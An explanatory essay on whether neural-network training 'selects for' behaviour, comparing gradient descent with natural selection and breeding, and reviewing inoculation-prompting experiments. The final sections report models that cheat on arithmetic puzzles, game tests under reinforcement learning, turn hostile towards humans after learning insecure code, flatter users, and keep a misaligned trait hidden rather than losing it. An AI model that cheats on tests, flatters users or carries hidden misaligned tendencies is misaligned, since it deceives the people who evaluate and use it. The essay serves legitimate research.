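AI researchers often say that training "selects for" some behaviour in a neural network. The philosophers who argue about statisticalism were writing about organisms, so applying their arguments to training goes beyond what they claimed. Whether the phrase fits depends on how training works.

A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are usually set by gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight and should turn an input of 2 into 6. If the weight is 1, the output is 2, and the loss, here the square of the error, is 16. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, is −16, so increasing the weight slightly would reduce the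 loss. The training program multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which becomes 1.8. The loss falls to 5.76, and after another step to 2.07. Large networks have billions of weights, and the program calculates a gradient for each one at every step. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of the training examples instead of all of them.

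### Calculating the loss and leaving offspring

Natural selection has no counterpart to the loss function used in training. A wolf catches a deer or starves, but neither the wolf nor its pack calculates its fitness, and mutations arise whether or not they would help. A geneticist can calculate fitness later by counting cubs. In training, the loss function exists before the behaviour does, and the program calculates gradients from it that determine how every weight changes. Gradient descent also doesn't need a variety of networks, since it changes a single network step by step without reproduction or death.

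This difference affects the objection that calling selection an optimizer treats a statistic as something that acts. The loss on a batch is also a statistic, since it is an average over examples. But the training program subtracts a multiple of the loss's gradient from the weights, and a different loss would have produced different weights. Nothing in the forest responds to the wolves' mean fitness in this way. Even if statisticalists are right about biology, then, someone who says that gradient descent optimizes the loss does not make this mistake. It doesn't follow that the trained network aims to reduce the loss, because the loss is part of the training program.

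Some procedures keep some networks and discard others. A developer might train 20 networks from different random starting weights, test them all and keep the best. Like Sotala's moth breeder, she picks from variants that already exist. Her choice explains why she has a good network rather than a bad one, but not how that network became good. Sober made a similar point in *The Nature of Selection* about a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any of the children learned. Gradient descent is more like teaching the children to read.

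Many rounds of selection, unlike a single round, can shape a network as well as choose it, because each round builds on the changes already kept. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026) discusses a procedure that Whitelam and colleagues analysed in 2021. A program makes a small random change to a network's weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, the program may still keep the change, but a larger rise makes this less likely. Whitelam and colleagues showed that this procedure approximates gradient descent with random noise. A network trained this way can therefore follow much the same course as one trained with calculated gradients.

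### Frank's law

Frank's 2025 formula for learning and natural selection has four terms:

change in *θ* = *M* × *f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* is whatever changes, such as the average value of a trait or a weight in a network. Frank calls *f* the force, which is usually the slope of performance with respect to *θ*. The metric *M* sets how far a given force moves *θ*. The bias *b* covers changes that don't come from the force, such as imperfect inheritance in organisms, and *ξ* is random noise that averages to zero.

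The four organisms in the Price equation example had trait values of 1, 1, 3 and 3 and left 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring. The variance of the trait is 1, and relative fitness (offspring divided by the average of 2) rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait. The metric is the variance and the force is the slope of relative fitness, so the average trait value should rise by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the result from the Price equation. For the network with one weight, the metric is the learning rate of 0.05 and the force is the downhill slope of 16, so the step is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The variance plays the same role in a population as the learning rate does in a network, and if either is zero, the force produces no change.

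Frank says that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that the processes it covers differ. In biology, natural processes determine the metric, whereas the designer of a learning algorithm chooses it. Most learning algorithms start with a rule for change and calculate the next state from it, but in nature the frequencies change first and the forces behind the change remain hidden.

The force, *f*, can also mean different things in a population and in gradient descent. In a population, it is the slope of a line fitted to the organisms' traits and offspring, and a confounder can produce such a slope. In the earlier example, the stags' antlers and number of calves both depended on food. Relative fitness rises by 0.25 for every 100 grams of antler, whether antlers help the stags to breed or only food does. The metric times the force is 50 grams in both cases. The bias is −25 grams if antlers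 matter and −50 grams if only food matters, so the formula gives the right total either way. But it assigns the same force to antlers even when they have no effect on breeding. In gradient descent, the program calculates how the loss would change if one weight changed and all the others stayed the same, so the force always measures an effect.

Shared equations are therefore poor evidence for either shared causes or statisticalism. Frank's formula is at least as general as the equations statisticalists cite, yet it covers gradient descent, in which the learning rate and the gradient plainly make a difference to the weights.

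### Following a lineage

Grimmer objects that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from any account of drift. His own derivation starts from a very large asexual population in which each organism's genotype is a list of numbers, like the weights of a network. Fitness depends on the genotype and the environment but not on the other organisms. A genotype whose loss is one unit lower has about 2.7 times as many offspring. Mutation makes small random changes in every direction. Because the population is so large, chance averages out and evolution is predictable.

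Because the organisms neither interbreed nor affect one another's fitness, a biologist can divide them into groups in any way, calculate how each group evolves, and add the groups back together in proportion to their growth. If the genotypes in a group form a narrow bell curve, selection moves the group's average genotype by the group's variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of fitness. This is a step of gradient descent, with the variance as the learning rate.

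Mutation widens the group in every generation, and the calculation breaks down if the group becomes too wide. Grimmer's solution is to pick a narrower group at random from within the current one and follow that instead. He illustrates this with people's heights. If heights have a variance of 100 and we divide the people into groups that each have a variance of 64, the averages of the groups have a variance of 36. Picking a group at random therefore shifts the average, typically by about 6 units. Grimmer identifies this shift with drift. Its size is not a free choice, because the noise must follow the rule

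noise variance = mutation variance − (next learning rate − present learning rate)

If the mutation variance is 0.01 and the learning rate stays at 0.05, the noise must have a variance of 0.01. If the learning rate falls to 0.04, the noise variance doubles to 0.02, because a narrower new group can be picked from more places. If the learning rate rises to 0.06, there is no noise. It can't rise faster than that, because only mutation can widen a group.

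Stochastic gradient descent with this noise simulates one lineage in an asexual population, provided that the steps are small compared with the curvature of the loss. The random batches correspond to an environment that changes between generations. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, doesn't simulate such a lineage without modification, because it moves the weights partly in the direction of a running average of past gradients (momentum). It can therefore keep moving across a region where the loss is flat, whereas only drift can move a lineage where fitness is flat. Grimmer modifies Adam so that past gradients only amplify the response to the present gradient, and the present gradient doesn't affect the size of its own step.

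The proof shows that a program can calculate what would happen to a lineage, not that training consists of births and deaths. A program that simulates a storm doesn't move air, and similarly the network on the developer's computer has no offspring, although the simulated organisms do. Ordinary training also lacks the noise that the proof requires.

### Whether the lineages make drift model-relative

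Grimmer uses a maze to illustrate the freedom to divide the population. All genotypes in its corridors are equally fit, those in its walls die, and fitness is higher beyond the only exit. The whole population escapes without drift, because mutation spreads it along the corridors until some organisms reach the exit. But if we follow one lineage and always pick the group in the middle, the lineage's average never moves, because fitness is the same throughout the corridors, and so the lineage never escapes. If we pick groups at random instead, the lineage almost always gets out eventually. Grimmer concludes that drift helped the first organism escape if we consider its lineage, but not if we consider the population.

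If we follow a single organism at a time, we can attribute every change within a lineage to drift. One organism has no variance for selection to act on, so its line of descent is a random walk. All selection is then between lineages, because some leave far more descendants than others. How we group the organisms doesn't change which ones are born or die.

Grimmer's result supports statisticalists on one point, since the share of a change that counts as drift can depend on how we divide the population. This seems to support Walsh's claim that a population undergoes drift only relative to a chosen model, though Grimmer is writing about Fisher and Wright and does not make the connection himself. But the two answers about the maze can both be true, because one concerns a lineage and the other a population. Grimmer also warns against treating facts about lineages as unreal. The groups are real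 collections of organisms, and any adaptation a lineage develops is part of the population's history.

Grimmer's drift also differs from the drift in the fruit fly cages. His total population evolves predictably, and every pattern of mutation occurs somewhere in it. The only randomness is in which lineage we follow. In a finite population, drift can change the frequencies in the whole population, however we choose lineages. The freedom to divide the population also depends on his assumptions. Among the cooperators and defectors, how many offspring each organism had depended on the share of cooperators in the whole population, so a biologist who calculated each group's evolution separately would get the wrong answer. In a sexual population, the choice of groups has to take account of who mates with whom.

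### Evolution and dog breeding as analogies

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that gradient descent won't reliably give an AI the goals its developers want. Their main argument compares training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but the people it produced want things like food and sex, and many of them use contraception. Similarly, a network could acquire goals that happened to go with low loss during training, and pursue them in situations where its developers would not want it to.

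If Sotala is right that selection has no single target, evolution didn't aim at one thing and produce another. But the argument can be made without assuming that it did. It requires only that a taste for sugar, for example, helped people survive when sugar was scarce and persisted when sugar became cheap. This is Darwinian selection, which statisticalists accept as causal, so the comparison with neural-network training doesn't depend on who is right about the equations.

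Critics reply that training is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Developers choose the examples and the loss, much as breeders choose which dogs have puppies and what conditions they live in. On this view, asking whether dogs pursue genetic fitness is misleading, because people bred them to behave well around humans. Most breeds seldom attack people unprompted, and critics cite dogs' lower stress hormone levels compared with wolves as evidence that breeding changed more than outward behaviour.

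The breeding analogy describes the developer's role better but offers limited reassurance, because breeders also get traits that come with the ones they choose. Selecting bulldogs for flat faces, for example, spread breathing difficulties that nobody wanted. Even some critics who prefer this analogy doubt that a superintelligent machine with a dog's psychology would bring about a good future.

The critics also see ways in which gradient descent is better than breeding. A breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to the training examples. A large language model can also describe in detail what its developers want, whereas a dog's genes don't encode what its owner wants. This matters if training can connect the description to the model's behaviour, but a model can describe a goal without pursuing it. Frank's formula applies to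 evolution, breeding and gradient descent alike, so it can't settle which analogy is better. Experiments on networks are a better guide, and some give direct evidence about what training selects for.

### The same answers with different instructions

In Sober's sorting toy, shaking selects for smallness but not for colour. By analogy, training selects for a trait only if the trait lowers the loss. The researchers who ran the experiments below don't make this comparison.

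In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on short mathematics questions with correct answers, which they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. In some runs they added an instruction before each question, but used the same answers in every run. They then tested the models on other kinds of questions without the instruction.

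| Instruction during training | Answers in the training data | Model's answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish, in capitals | Spanish, in capitals |
| Always speak in Spanish | Spanish, in capitals | English, often in capitals |
| Always capitalize responses | Spanish, in capitals | Spanish, hardly ever in capitals |

The same answers lowered the loss in every training run, but the models learned different habits. The answers alone were not enough to predict those habits, just as the number of calves that stags with each antler size leave is not enough to predict how antlers will evolve.

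The loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words of the training answer, helps to explain the result. Suppose the model would use Spanish with a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.99 with it. In the simplest such model, the push towards Spanish is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. To test this, they first trained a smaller model to use Spanish when told "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. A corresponding sentence about Alice, whom they had associated with capitals, had a weaker effect.

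Without the instruction, training selected for answering in Spanish. With it, always speaking Spanish had almost no advantage over speaking Spanish when told to, which the model could already do. "Training selects for Spanish" is ambiguous between these two habits, because both produce the same answers in training. Adding the instruction changes what goes into the training program, not just how somebody describes the training, so this isn't the model-relativity that Walsh had in mind.

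In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. This is like repainting the balls in Sober's toy to find out whether colour matters. Models did much better on the test if the researchers had instructed them during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. Unrelated instructions, such as ones about shoe size, worked much less well.

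The analogy with the toy is imperfect because looking for ambiance lowers the loss in training, whereas a ball's colour never helps it to fall. Training therefore selected for the shortcut as well as for reading the reviews properly. Another of Tan and colleagues' experiments is a better example of selection *of* a trait. Language models that learn to write insecure code also tend to express hostility towards humans when asked about other subjects. The training data contain no hostile statements, so making them can't have lowered the loss, but the tendency to make them accompanied some change that did. If that change was towards a generally malicious character, which made insecure code more likely, there may have been selection *for* the character and only selection *of* the statements. When an instruction during training described the model as malicious and evil, the models still learned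 to write insecure code but expressed much less hostility.

These results come from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included a sentence about passing the test. Without that sentence, they almost never cheated. But in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) cite work which found that such instructions protect only partly against cheating in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a score for its own attempts. They also cite evidence that part of the effect comes from training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content.

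The unwanted trait may also remain in the model. Africa and Holmes trained models on reckless advice together with an instruction that described it, and added some examples of good advice. In the cases where the comparison was informative, between 12% and 32% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when a user typed the instruction. Replacing the instruction with a new symbol that users can't type reduced this to at most 8%, but they found that the method hides the trait rather than deleting it. This suggests that training selected for giving reckless advice in response to the instruction, rather than against reckless advice.

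Predicting what a model will learn doesn't always require a full account of the causes. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction produced an unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that behaviour during training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The method failed in the fifth, where none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand. Small changes in wording could also matter, as in an experiment on flattery where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."
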